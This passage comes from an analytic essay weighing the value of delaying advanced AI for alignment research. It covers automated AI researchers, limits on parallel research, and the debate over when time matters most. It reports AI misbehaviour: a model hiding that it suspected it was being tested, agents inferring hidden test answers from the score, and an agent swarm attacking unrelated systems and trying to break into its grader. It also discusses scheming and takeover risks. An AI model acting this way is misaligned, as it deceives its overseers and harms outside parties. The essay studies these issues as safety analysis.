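*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) is an example of the nearer-term work. It describes the *natural language autoencoder*, a tool built at Anthropic from two copies of a language model. One copy turns the numbers inside the model under study into a written description, and the other tries to recover the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the recovered numbers match the originals, so the description has to carry information about them. Before the release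 of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool helped auditors find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

Lindsey gives several reasons for the change, and a shortage of time only partly explains it. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only what a model writes may miss problems. AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to conceal forbidden actions, and someone has to investigate why. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has also proved difficult, whereas turning its internal activity into text works well enough that Anthropic uses it in monitoring, though not yet as a main safeguard. For these reasons, a team with plenty of time might have made the same choice.

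Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. Nanda and colleagues say they can't rule out that the more ambitious goals would work with enough time and investment. A commenter on their essay objected that planning backwards from a practical goal steers people away from major discoveries, because people can almost never predict how a breakthrough will be useful. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps.

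Both may be right, depending on the time available. Suppose a researcher must choose between a project that would lower the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points within a year and one that would lower it by 20 points after ten years. If the researcher is sure of having one year but sees less than a 10% chance of having ten, the short project has the larger expected benefit. A credible promise of a long delay could raise that chance to 30% and reverse the choice. A series of two-month delays, each announced at the last moment, would not reverse it even if they added up to ten years, because researchers would have spent those years on short projects.

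Adding up the value of single months can understate the value of a long delay that researchers know about in advance. This is because people who expect little time tend to abandon serial work first, and a long delay would help that work most.

Other groups are still pursuing a full understanding of neural networks despite Anthropic's decision. Cammarata reports that in a preliminary check of one modern language model, he and his colleagues could explain all but about 2 to 4% of what its neurons respond to, though the figure depends on what counts as a single meaning. He wants researchers to study neurons and circuits directly and have AI agents test the explanations in large numbers. If he is right, recognising the old mistake was the slow part, and many people and AI agents can share much of the remaining work.

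## Whether many AI researchers can replace calendar time

AI systems may soon supply far more alignment researchers than the field could ever recruit. Wen, Qiu and colleagues suggest in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that thousands of AI agents working in parallel could in principle compress months of human research into hours. If so, delaying advanced AI by a few months might make little difference to its safety.

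In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million AI researchers. They divide the roughly 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) that OpenAI can generate in a day by about 500,000, the number AI agents used in one test on research tasks that ran for up to eight hours. They allow for a tenfold error in either direction, and they assume that AI as good as top experts will cost about as much to run as current models.

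### More copies or faster thinking

A workforce that size could be 20 million copies working at human speed, or fewer copies that think faster. The difference is large for serial research, in which each thought depends on the one before. Extra copies don't shorten that chain of thoughts, but a system that thinks ten times as fast gets through it in a tenth of the time.

To include thinking speed in the formula for a project's minimum length, split the serial research time S into U months of thinking and V months of waiting, for example for training runs to finish. If the project needs W person-months of labour, N copies that each think k times as fast as a person will take at least

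max(U/k + V, W/(N·k))

months. More copies reduce only the second term. Faster thinking reduces both, but it doesn't touch V. If one of Soares's 25-year chunks were 24 years of thinking and one of waiting, AI that thinks 30 times as fast could finish it in under two years. If it were 15 years of thinking and 10 of waiting, the same AI would still need ten and a half.

An example with invented numbers shows how little a hundredfold increase in research labour can achieve. A project takes ten weeks, made up of five weeks of work that a team can divide, four weeks of thinking that has to be done in sequence, and one week when everybody waits for a training run. The company then multiplies its research labour by 100.

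| How the labour grows | Divisible work | Thinking in order | Waiting | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times as many copies | 0.05 weeks | 4 weeks | 1 week | 5.05 weeks | 2 times |
| 10 times as many copies, each 10 times as fast | 0.05 weeks | 0.4 weeks | 1 week | 1.45 weeks | 7 times |
| Same number of copies, each 100 times as fast | 0.05 weeks | 0.04 weeks | 1 week | 1.09 weeks | 9 times |

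Even unlimited labour could not make this project more than ten times as fast, because of the week spent waiting.

AI researchers who considered a similar case also expected a modest speed-up. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine 30 digital copies of every colleague, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which is 900 times as much labour. They guessed that AI progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast, and most said the main constraint would be the time experiments take to run. They were very unsure, and the interviews took place in March 2024, when AI agents did little research.

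### Trammell's ceiling on parallel research

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Phil Trammell (2026) distinguishes making goods from making discoveries. A company that doubles its workers, machines and land can always make twice as many goods by doing everything twice, but two research teams that do the same work discover no more than one would. Doubling the inputs to research therefore speeds up progress only to the extent that researchers can split the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

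Standard models of growth allow for diminishing returns but set no limit on speed. Chan and colleagues use a common one,

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ,

where A is the quality of AI software, E is research labour, β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how strongly progress responds to labour. Averaging estimates from three areas of AI research, they take λ to be 1.40 and β to be 1.01. Taken literally, a hundredfold rise in labour would then make progress about 630 times as fast overnight. Greenblatt's formula, in which labour has an exponent of 0.55, gives about 13 times if compute stays fixed. The gap between 13 and 630 shows how little anyone knows about increases on this scale. Chan and colleagues point out that economists have checked such models only against growth of a few per cent a year.

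Trammell thinks no exponent can be right for arbitrarily large increases. However many of today's engineers join a robot factory, he argues, they will not double its productivity within ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds. He therefore adds another quantity, *parallelization technology*, which covers everything that helps researchers divide, coordinate and combine their work. One example is the software Anthropic developed for running AI agents in teams. A simple way to write his idea is to replace E in the formula with

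min(X, P),

where X is the raw amount of research labour and P is the most that current parallelization technology can put to use. Once X exceeds P, additional researchers contribute nothing until somebody raises P.

What happens after AI automates research then depends on how fast P rises.

| Growth of parallelization technology | Progress after research is automated |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research inputs | Accelerates as the standard models predict |
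| Slower than research inputs but faster than the technology itself | Still accelerates explosively, but later |
| Only fast enough for steady exponential growth | May become faster, but does not keep accelerating |

The usual case for an intelligence explosion (AI progress that accelerates until years of advances take months or less) depends on the ratio λ/β. If it is above 1, automated researchers improve AI faster than new ideas get harder to find. With the averages above, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before, and progress is ten times as fast after roughly 17 months. Trammell considers a ratio above 1 necessary but not enough, since nobody has measured how fast P can grow. The ratio is also uncertain, since its 90% range includes values below 1 in two of the three research areas.

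AI could raise the ceiling a long way. New copies can start with everything their colleagues know, and they can exchange code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects a large one-off gain from this. But copies of the same model share the same biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have developed quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Researchers may also do the easily divided tasks first, leaving tasks that are increasingly hard to divide, a point *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) credits to him.

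In a small experiment in *AgentRxiv* (2025), three AI-run laboratories working in parallel reached given levels of accuracy sooner than a single laboratory did. The three cost $280 in total, compared with $92 for the single laboratory, and some of their work was redundant.

Trammell does not predict that these limits will prevent or even delay an intelligence explosion. He wants someone to measure them by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem and a fixed amount of time. Until someone does, any estimate of how fast a million AI researchers would make progress is a guess.

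### What extra AI labour cannot shorten

Some of the waiting in alignment research has causes that neither more copies nor faster thinking would remove.

- Large training runs can take three months or more. Developers can avoid some of that by repeatedly improving a model they already have, but Chan and colleagues find it unclear how far this can go.
- Experiments need compute. If useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion. If small experiments are a good guide to large models, compute is less of an obstacle.
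- People need time to check results, and to decide whether to trust an AI's own account of them.
- Nobody can confirm that a method works on a stronger model until that model exists.

Computation also has serial steps. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2026) argue that some problems in mathematical reasoning, physical simulation and decision-making consist of steps that each depend on the last, so extra processors cannot efficiently speed them up. Faster chips could, but they take time to design and manufacture.

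Human checking can hold back research even if AI does nearly everything else. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives the limit. Suppose human researchers supply labour L and AI can do a share α of the tasks. With unlimited compute, total research capacity still cannot exceed

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)),

where σ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. If AI can do 90% of the tasks and σ is 0.5, the limit is 100 times what the people could do alone. If σ is close to zero, so that every task is essential, it is only ten times.

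The limit disappears as AI takes over the last human tasks. This fits the more optimistic result in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. In the paper's simulation, fully automating software research, with 5% automation elsewhere, leads to a singularity, meaning growth without limit, within six years. A company racing to improve capabilities has a strong incentive to automate those last tasks, while a company that requires human approval of its alignment results chooses to keep the limit.

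### Carlsmith's conditions for automating alignment research

How much people will need to check is a central question in a 2025 essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. He asks how developers could safely obtain AI that does every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He thinks they have a real chance, if they meet three conditions:

1. They must be able to evaluate the research, including work that they can't test by experiment or check with formal methods such as proofs.
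2. They must prevent *scheming*, in which an AI secretly works against its developers to gain power, or get safe expert-level research even from AIs that scheme.
3. They must provide enough time, data, compute and staff.

Some kinds of research are harder to evaluate than others. Some work can be judged by a number, such as the rate at which a model cheats. Other work resembles ordinary science, where people argue over what a result means but can settle many disputes with another experiment. Carlsmith worries most about conceptual research, such as whether an overall safety plan makes sense, because people can judge it only by thinking and arguing, which has a poor record of producing agreement. Researchers can usually assume that a human colleague is trying to do good work, but they may not be able to assume this of an AI. A scheming AI might sabotage its research or hold back its best ideas.

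He proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to build better ways of judging the rest. AI researchers could run thousands of tests of a method such as debate, in which two AIs argue opposite sides of a question, to see whether a judge who starts out ignorant reaches the right answer. Developers would then use the methods that passed to judge conceptual research. The plan makes good use of parallel labour, but its stages have to happen in order.

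In a later essay about restraining AI development, Carlsmith writes that even if AIs do all the alignment work, "it still matters how much time they have". At every stage of development, somebody has to learn enough to make the next generation safe before a company builds it. AI labour can speed up this work, but it can also make the next generation arrive sooner. He considers running out of time an extremely serious possibility even with expert-level AI researchers, and says he has no remedy except to make more time for the work.

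### What AI alignment researchers have achieved so far

Two Anthropic experiments from 2026 tested AI agents on the kind of problem Carlsmith considers easiest to automate, one where a score measures progress.

In April, Wen and colleagues had nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 work on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one. People may one day have to supervise AI more capable than they are in much the same way. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if trained on correct answers. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 combined hours of work that cost about $18,000.

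One agent would have needed 33 days to work 800 hours, so using nine agents saved up to four weeks. When the agents chose their own directions, they soon converged on a few approaches and improved more slowly. Assigning each agent a different direction largely prevented this. That simple fix, which Trammell would call parallelization technology, came from the human researchers.

The results were weaker outside the original setting. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, but a second method failed on coding. When the researchers tried another of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model than those in the experiment, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they applied it badly. The agents also found ways to cheat that the researchers had not predicted, such as working out hidden test answers by changing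 one prediction at a time and watching the score.

The larger experiment, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), covered ten known faults, including deception, flattery of users and compliance with jailbreaks. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods, testing them on a small model and sharing the results. The best methods closed between 26% (for flattery) and 96% (for exploiting loopholes in a task) of the gap to a perfect score. Models trained with these methods also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, and the improvement carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

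For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the faults, and on all seven the agents overtook the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. Each agent cost about $4 an hour and each person $150. But the people couldn't test and revise their ideas before submitting them, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts per fault, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest. Agents given a human idea to start from did no better than agents left to themselves, which may be more informative than the comparison with people.

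Chen and colleagues also ran a test closer to real development, in which Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. Its work closed 65% of the measured safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. That is a strong result for so little time, but it covers only the ten faults, and nobody tested whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

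These experiments are good evidence that AI can already do a lot of alignment research where results can be scored and tests are quick. Each test by Chen and colleagues took about half an hour of training on one chip, so every agent could try about 30 methods in two days and learn from each one. If a fault appeared only after a model had worked on its own for two days, 30 rounds of testing would take two months. More agents could try more ideas in each round, but each round would still take two days. Chen and colleagues warn that for this reason alignment may come to improve more slowly than capabilities.

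### If AI speeds up capabilities more than alignment

There are other reasons to expect capability research to gain more than safety research. It has more clear scores for agents to work towards, and companies have a stronger commercial motive to automate it. In Larsen and Dean's example of an AI company, capability research gets 16 times as much compute as the category that includes safety. Mistakes in capability research are also easier to recover from. A company whose training run fails can start another, but Carlsmith points out that it might not get a second attempt after a flawed safety argument for a dangerous model.

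Carlsmith thinks alignment experiments often need much less compute than capability experiments, so a shortage of chips could slow them less. AIs that flatter or cheat are poor researchers in both fields, so companies that want faster capability research have a reason to fix some of these faults. Nobody has yet directly compared how much AI researchers speed up alignment work and capability work.

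The comparison matters for delay. Suppose takeoff requires 24 months of capability research at today's speed, and AI makes capability research c times as fast and alignment research a times as fast. For simplicity, assume both numbers are constant. Takeoff then lasts 24/c months, during which alignment researchers do 24·a/c months' worth of work at today's speed. Each month of delay adds another a months' worth.

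| | Length of takeoff | Alignment work done | Added by one month of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No speed-up | 24 months | 24 months' worth | 1 month's worth |
| Both ten times as fast | 2.4 months | 24 months' worth | 10 months' worth |
| Capabilities ten times as fast, alignment three times | 2.4 months | 7.2 months' worth | 3 months' worth |

If AI makes capabilities and alignment research both ten times as fast, alignment researchers get as much done before the end of takeoff as they would have without AI. But each month of delay then adds ten times as much research, so calendar time becomes more valuable. If the longest serial chain of alignment research is equally likely to take any time from 0 to 50 years without AI, a month of delay raises the chance of finishing it in time by a sixth of a percentage point. If AI gets through the chain ten times as fast, the same month raises that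 chance by about 1.7 points. Extra copies of the AI would not have this effect, because they would not speed up the chain.

If AI speeds up alignment research only threefold, 24 months' worth of research would take 8 months, so 5.6 months of delay would be needed on top of a 2.4-month takeoff. AI can't speed up some steps at all. A series of experiments with six months of unavoidable waiting would need at least 3.6 months more than the takeoff allows, however much AI labour was available.

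Delay loses its value if AI researchers finish everything that safety requires before takeoff ends. AI labour would then have made extra time unnecessary, as hoped. Delay is also worth much less if it takes the AI researchers away. A rule that keeps a new model out of capability research but lets it work on alignment preserves the rate in the table, where each month of delay adds ten months' worth of research. A complete shutdown of AI systems would leave human researchers to work at their old speed, so each month would again add only one month's worth.

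## Whether time is worth more once stronger models exist

Many people in AI safety expect a month of delay shortly before dangerous AI arrives to be worth more than a month of delay today, partly because AI researchers will work faster by then. Some conclude that slowing down too early achieves little or even does harm.

*Crunch time* is the period shortly before developers deploy critically dangerous models. According to *Slowing AI*, an essay about that period, researchers will probably have stronger models to experiment on by then and a clearer idea of what the dangerous ones will look like, so they can choose their projects better. Governments and companies will probably be more aware of the risk. A company also can't take on the *alignment tax*, the extra work and expense of making a model safe, until it has that model.

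The value of buying time also depends on the number of researchers. Akash (2022), in *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time*, urged alignment researchers to work on slowing AI down. One reader objected that there were perhaps 300 of them against 30,000 people advancing capabilities, which seemed to make buying time 100 times less efficient. Another replied that the 30,000 don't affect the comparison, because they shorten the time available for either activity. One of 300 equally productive researchers does about 0.3% of the work. To achieve as much by buying time, that person would have to give the field a little over one extra day for each year spent trying. In a field of 3,000, about three hours would be enough.

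Each month of delay becomes more valuable as the alignment field grows. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) estimates that the effective altruism community, which supplies much of the money and staff for AI safety, grew by 10 to 25% a year in the past. If the alignment field grew at those rates, a month three years from now would be worth 1.3 to 2 times as much as a month today, even if nothing else changed.

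### Christiano's exchange rate

In early 2023, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the method of training models on human feedback, discussed whether safety researchers should avoid work that makes AI more capable. He thought that faster progress now tends to mean slower progress later. If somebody makes AI look a year more advanced than it otherwise would, investment, chip production and the training of new engineers speed up by less than a year, because they take time. Progress also depends on these, so he found it plausible that the most dangerous systems would arrive only half a year sooner.

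In that example, the world loses a year of working with today's models and gains half a year of working with stronger ones. If later years are twice as valuable for safety as present ones, the loss and the gain cancel.

Christiano gave only this one case, but a general condition for delay follows from it by running the example backwards. Let a month now be worth v and a later month be worth w, and let c be the catch-up share. A delay of D months adds D months now and removes c·D months later, when unused chips, money and ideas speed progress up again. The net gain is

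D · (v − c·w),

which is positive only if

c < v/w.

Delaying now therefore helps only if the catch-up share is smaller than the value of time now divided by the value of time later. The table shows the net gain from a 12-month delay, in months of present-day research.

| A later month is worth | No catch-up | Catch-up share 0.25 | Catch-up share 0.5 | Catch-up share 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the same as a month now | 12 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
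| 2 times as much | 12 | 6 | 0 | −6 |
| 4 times as much | 12 | 0 | −12 | −24 |
| 10 times as much | 12 | −18 | −48 | −78 |

Without catch-up, delay never leaves alignment researchers worse off, however little they can do with the extra time, because they keep all the later months. With full catch-up, they gain early months but lose the same number of later ones. The six-month pause in the earlier example added six months before level A and removed four after it, so it would break even if each later month were worth one and a half times as much as an earlier one.

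Nobody has measured how much more later time is worth or how much of a delay is lost to catch-up. Christiano thought most of the safety community's work at the time was at least ten times less valuable than work done closer to a catastrophe, although the average gap was smaller. He still judged that faster progress in 2023 was probably harmful on balance. If half of a delay is later lost to catch-up, this implies he valued later time, on average, at less than twice as much as present time. His guess of a half was about the effect of making AI more impressive, and the share could be quite different for a law that restricts chips or training runs.

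He thought the balance had changed around the time of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. If somebody had built GPT-3 in 2010, he wrote, the world might have reached 2023's capabilities by 2018, with slower progress afterward and more good safety research already done. By this reasoning, time before GPT-3 was worth so little that speeding up AI progress was a good trade. He added that he might well decide later that even the time gained in 2023 had been worth much less than time nearer the end.

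### Growth of the field during a delay

The simple condition leaves out one benefit of an early delay. If the alignment field grows every year, a delay now means that more people will be at work when crunch time comes. Suppose the field grows by a fraction g each year and crunch time lasts L years. For a short delay, the condition becomes

c < v/w + g·L.

If growth is 20% a year and crunch time lasts 1.5 years, the extra term is 0.3. In Christiano's example, delay would then be worthwhile if the catch-up share were below 0.8, rather than below 0.5.

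This correction applies only if growth depends on the passage of time rather than on what models can do. Some of it does, because training researchers and building institutions take years however capable the models are. But Christiano expected spending on safety to rise as the risks became more immediate, which would make growth depend on capabilities. A delay would then postpone the new money and people along with the models, and most of the extra term would disappear.

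### Amodei's case for slowing down now

Amodei wrote in September 2026 that slowing AI had made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. The models of that period could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception, cheating or cyberattacks. He compared studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. He thought companies could greatly reduce the risk if they gained a year or two and used it for alignment.

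In terms of the condition above, Amodei thinks the ratio v/w was close to zero in 2023 and has since risen a lot, because what was then the later time has now arrived. He and Christiano agree on the principle but differ by several years on when present time became worth having. We can partly check this by asking whether researchers could have made recent discoveries without the AI models of 2026.

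Amodei's own example is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Without being asked, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Individual agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the swarm tried to break into the software that graded its work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The example supports his argument because models that could barely act as agents could not have revealed this kind of failure.

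The natural language autoencoder also supports his view. It revealed that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested without saying so. To study how a model behaves when it suspects a test, researchers need a model that can recognise one. The tool also depends on language models good enough to describe a model's internal activity accurately.

The experiments by Chen and colleagues fit his argument less well. Recent models did the research, but they developed their training methods on a small model far from the frontier. Cammarata's argument that interpretability took a wrong turn goes back even further, to an image-recognition network that he and Olah examined in 2019.

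On balance, these cases support Amodei's claim that current models are worth studying, especially for failures that appear only when AI acts on its own for long periods. They are weaker evidence that one more year would greatly reduce the risk, because that depends on how much remains to be learned and how quickly researchers can learn it. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, a 2026 survey of the field, finds that much of the progress came in the last four or five years, as researchers turned to language models. Its guess is that alignment is 10 to 20% done. At that rate, a year or two would help but would leave most of the work unfinished. Lifland also doubts that a year or two would be enough, even with AI doing much of the research.

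### Belrose's argument from feedback

Stronger models might be so useful to alignment researchers that a pause would do more harm than good. Nora Belrose, a researcher at the open-source AI group EleutherAI, made this case in September 2023. She argued that nobody gets a complex system right on the first attempt, so researchers make AI safe by observing what it does wrong, correcting it and trying again. A pause would limit them to models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align pretty well.

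Her evidence was the history of the field. Before GPT-3, alignment researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study, so they worked on theory, debated philosophy and ran small experiments. She judged that this work had done very little good and might have done harm by spreading misleading ideas. The useful advances, such as training on human feedback, came with large language models and also made those models more capable. She expected a pause to return researchers to the earlier conditions, with plausible but false theories becoming entrenched because no experiment could refute them. She also feared that progress after a pause would be so fast that researchers would have much less time to correct each new system.

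One reader replied that the early theorists' failure does not show that their successors are succeeding. If training on human feedback only teaches a model to play a more agreeable character, both approaches could fail. The events of 2026 also weaken part of her case. She found it hard to imagine how GPT-4 could be much better aligned, which would leave little to learn from studying it for longer. But agents that attack unrelated targets and try to hack their grader could be much better aligned, and a pause today would give researchers plenty of unexplained misbehaviour to study.

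Her argument gets stronger the longer a pause lasts. Suppose each month of study reveals a fifth of what is still unknown about a model.

| Months spent on one model | Share of its lessons learned | Added by the last month |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36% | 16% |
| 6 | 74% | 7% |
| 12 | 93% | 2% |
| 24 | 99.5% | 0.1% |

If developers release a new model every two months, researchers learn barely a third of what they could from each one before the next arrives. Under these assumptions, a few months' delay is valuable, but the second year of a pause adds almost nothing. Researchers would learn about twice as much from twelve months split evenly among four models, each offering the same amount of new information, as from twelve months on one. People who accept Belrose's premise therefore have a reason to prefer pacing to a long pause. The calculation leaves out theoretical work, which doesn't use up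 a model in this way, and the safety of the later models, which a regulator would have to consider.

### Will lessons from today's models still apply?

Amodei and Belrose both assume that what researchers learn from one generation of models helps with the next, but some of it may not. A model that can detect tests may behave well only during them, and as models get better at detecting tests, researchers can learn less from watching them. Claude Opus 4.6 already identified some situations as possible tests without saying so.

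Trying to fix a fault that is easy to see can also be dangerous. Byrnes (2023), in *“Endgame Safety” for AGI*, pointed out that researchers who catch an early AGI deceiving people may not know how to stop it. Their training might leave the AI just as deceptive but harder to catch. Or they might find that the whole design is wrong and have no time to start again.

Technical results don't always carry over to larger models either. Wen and colleagues tried their method on a far larger model and it achieved almost nothing, though they may have applied it badly. This could be an argument for waiting until the larger models exist, since developers can only learn that a method fails on a strong model by trying it. But it also suggests that developers should expect some bad surprises at the end and want enough time to deal with them.

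### Work that does not need stronger models

Byrnes accepts that some safety work has to wait. For example, engineers cannot check each line of an AGI's code for dangerous bugs before anyone has written it. But he objects to hurrying towards that stage. He argues that reaching it years sooner has the same effect as putting every alignment researcher into hibernation for those years. Without the hurry, they could work on problems that are already open and still do the work that had to wait afterwards.

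This is a good objection to speeding up if the endgame lasts equally long whenever it begins, because delay then adds early years without shortening the endgame. Christiano argued that faster progress now might make the endgame longer. Byrnes doubts this because it requires guessing which shortages will hold back capabilities and which will hold back safety, and in what order. He also thought in 2023 that enough chips already existed for a fast takeoff once somebody knew how to build AGI, so withholding more chips would not change the takeoff's speed much.

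He adds that some of the early work has to be done one step at a time, including persuading sceptical colleagues, which is slow. Early safety results can also influence which kind of AI developers build, whereas a safer design proposed near the end would have trouble catching up with one that is almost finished.

One of his readers thought that alignment researchers would eventually have run out of useful things to do if machine learning had stopped at its 2007 level for fifty years, but that the field in 2023 was still very far from that point. If so, v was higher in 2023 than Amodei allows, although he could reply that the available work would not have prevented the failures of 2026.

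### Saving the delay for the end

If late months are the most valuable, it seems best to save any slowdown for them. A late delay also loses less to catch-up, at least in a simple two-period model. Each month of late delay is worth w, and catch-up cancels a share c of that delay by removing months of the same value. The net gain is w·(1 − c), which is positive whenever c is below 1, even when an early delay would do harm.

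If companies can slow down only by giving up their lead, they must choose between delaying early and delaying late, because a company six months ahead of its rivals can use those six months only once. *Slowing AI* recommends policies that avoid using up the lead too early. A temporary ban on training runs above 10^25 operations (a measure of the total computation in a run) would hold back the leaders while others caught up. Raising the price of compute would slow all companies about equally, and making it harder for ideas to spread would slow the followers more than the leaders.

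Governments are in a different position because, according to *Slowing AI*, an early law that slows AI development would mostly make similar laws more likely later. Lifland hopes an immediate pause would have a similar effect abroad by showing China that the United States is serious about an agreement. Even if the months gained now add little to research, they might be valuable if they help secure years of delay when models are more dangerous.

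Saving a delay for the end also requires knowing when the end is near. In an earlier essay about Amodei's proposal, which he quotes in his newer one, Häggström imagines someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon without knowing where the edge is. He says Amodei wants to slow to about 50 km/h, when the only safe choice is to stop. After reading that Anthropic would wait 14 days, he changed the 50 km/h to 85.

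The forecasts are too uncertain to time a short pause well. Changing one assumption in ronbodkin's model moved the predicted date for automating nearly all white-collar work by 20 months. Anyone who plans to pause for the last six months before that point could easily start a year too early or miss those months. Byrnes warned in 2023 that the endgame might already have begun. Amodei now writes of "this most treacherous stretch of the journey", so he evidently thinks the valuable months have started.

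A late pause might also be the hardest to bring about. Byrnes expects that when AGI seems within reach, many powerful actors will want to race to build it, and a careful developer will fear that somebody less careful is about to deploy. The means to slow down may also be missing. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* notes that people have paid much more attention to whether to slow down than to how.

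The choice between an early delay and a late one also depends on how likely each is to happen. Suppose later months are worth twice as much as present ones and the catch-up share is a quarter in both cases. A month of delay now then gains the equivalent of half a month of present research, while a month of delay near the end gains the equivalent of one and a half months. Someone who could campaign for only one of them should choose the late delay if it is more than a third as likely to happen as the early one. If later months are worth four times as much, the early delay gains nothing, so the late one is better if it has any chance of happening.

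Experience so far partly supports both sides. The 2023 open letter did not stop any leading laboratory. In September 2026, leaders of some of the largest AI companies backed a slowdown, as Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. According to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (2026), Elon Musk and Altman quickly supported Amodei's call for a slowdown, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did so more cautiously, but the Trump White House pushed back. Stronger models have evidently made it easier to ask for a slowdown. Anthropic's own steps have been small, which suggests that a long slowdown is still difficult to get.

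### Forethought's comparison of short and long timelines

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares how much effect an effort to make AI go well would have if AI fully automated AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It points out that later dates would give the field more time to grow and to understand the problem, though people often assume that work aimed at the earliest date matters most because the danger is greatest and fewer people are prepared.

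It also accounts for how good the future would be without an AI takeover, which calculations about takeover risk alone leave out. The benefit of preventing a takeover is the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of that future. Even if AI never seizes power, a handful of people might, or a war or an engineered pandemic could ruin the future. Two of the researchers separately estimated the chance of getting through all such dangers and reaching a future close to the best possible, assuming no AI takeover.

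| AI research fully automated by the end of | Estimate by the first researcher | Estimate by the second researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

The two sets of estimates differ about fivefold for 2027, but both are highest for 2035, at roughly 30 to 50% above 2027. On those figures, preventing one percentage point of takeover risk in 2035 is worth as much as preventing about 1.3 to 1.5 points in 2027. The estimates for 2027 are lower mainly because a sudden takeoff could let a few people seize power, and those for 2045 are lower mainly because authoritarian governments, especially China's, would probably have more influence. The 2045 figure is given as 0.14, but the factors behind it multiply to about 0.16, which narrows the gap with 2035 without changing the order.

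Forethought gives different advice to different groups. Experienced researchers who can start immediately can probably do the most to prevent an AI takeover if AI arrives early, since skilled people would be scarcer than money. Funders can probably do more if it arrives nearer 2035, because new organisations need time before they can spend tens of billions of dollars well. Forethought tentatively advises people who want to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing coups, to concentrate on arrival dates ten or more years away, when humanity is more likely to have avoided a takeover. The researchers call some of their numbers illegible guesses, and say that if they had made the estimates on another day, they could easily have ranked the earliest date first.

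Forethought's later dates describe worlds in which AI turned out to be harder to build, so these results don't estimate what a delay would do. Forethought expects takeoff to be slower in those worlds for the same reason. Slower takeoff accounts for much of the advantage, because weaker AI that people already trust would have longer to help control its successors. A law that moved the same technology from 2027 to 2035 would not make it harder to build, and catch-up might make takeoff faster. The law would still allow more years for training researchers and spending money well, and it would also give China more years to catch up unless the law applied there too.

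## Compute overhang and what happens when training resumes

An early delay can leave alignment researchers worse off if companies later make up too much of the lost progress. Many people expect this to happen because of *compute overhang*, a stock of computing power that developers could use immediately. They use the term for two different situations.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a kind of hardware overhang that can arise without any restraint on AI. If a developer discovers how to build human-level AI when the world already has far more chips than one such system needs, that developer can immediately run a huge number of copies or make the system think much faster.

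A pause can create the other kind of overhang. Governments stop companies from training stronger models, but factories keep making chips. When the pause ends, companies can train with far more compute than they used for their last model.

Critics of delay appeal to two kinds of overhang. Bostrom's kind makes AI expand faster after somebody has built it. If that is the danger, it may be safer to build advanced AI early, before chips are plentiful. A pause overhang helps companies build advanced AI faster once the pause ends, which is an argument against restricting training while chip production continues.

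### Altman's argument for arriving early

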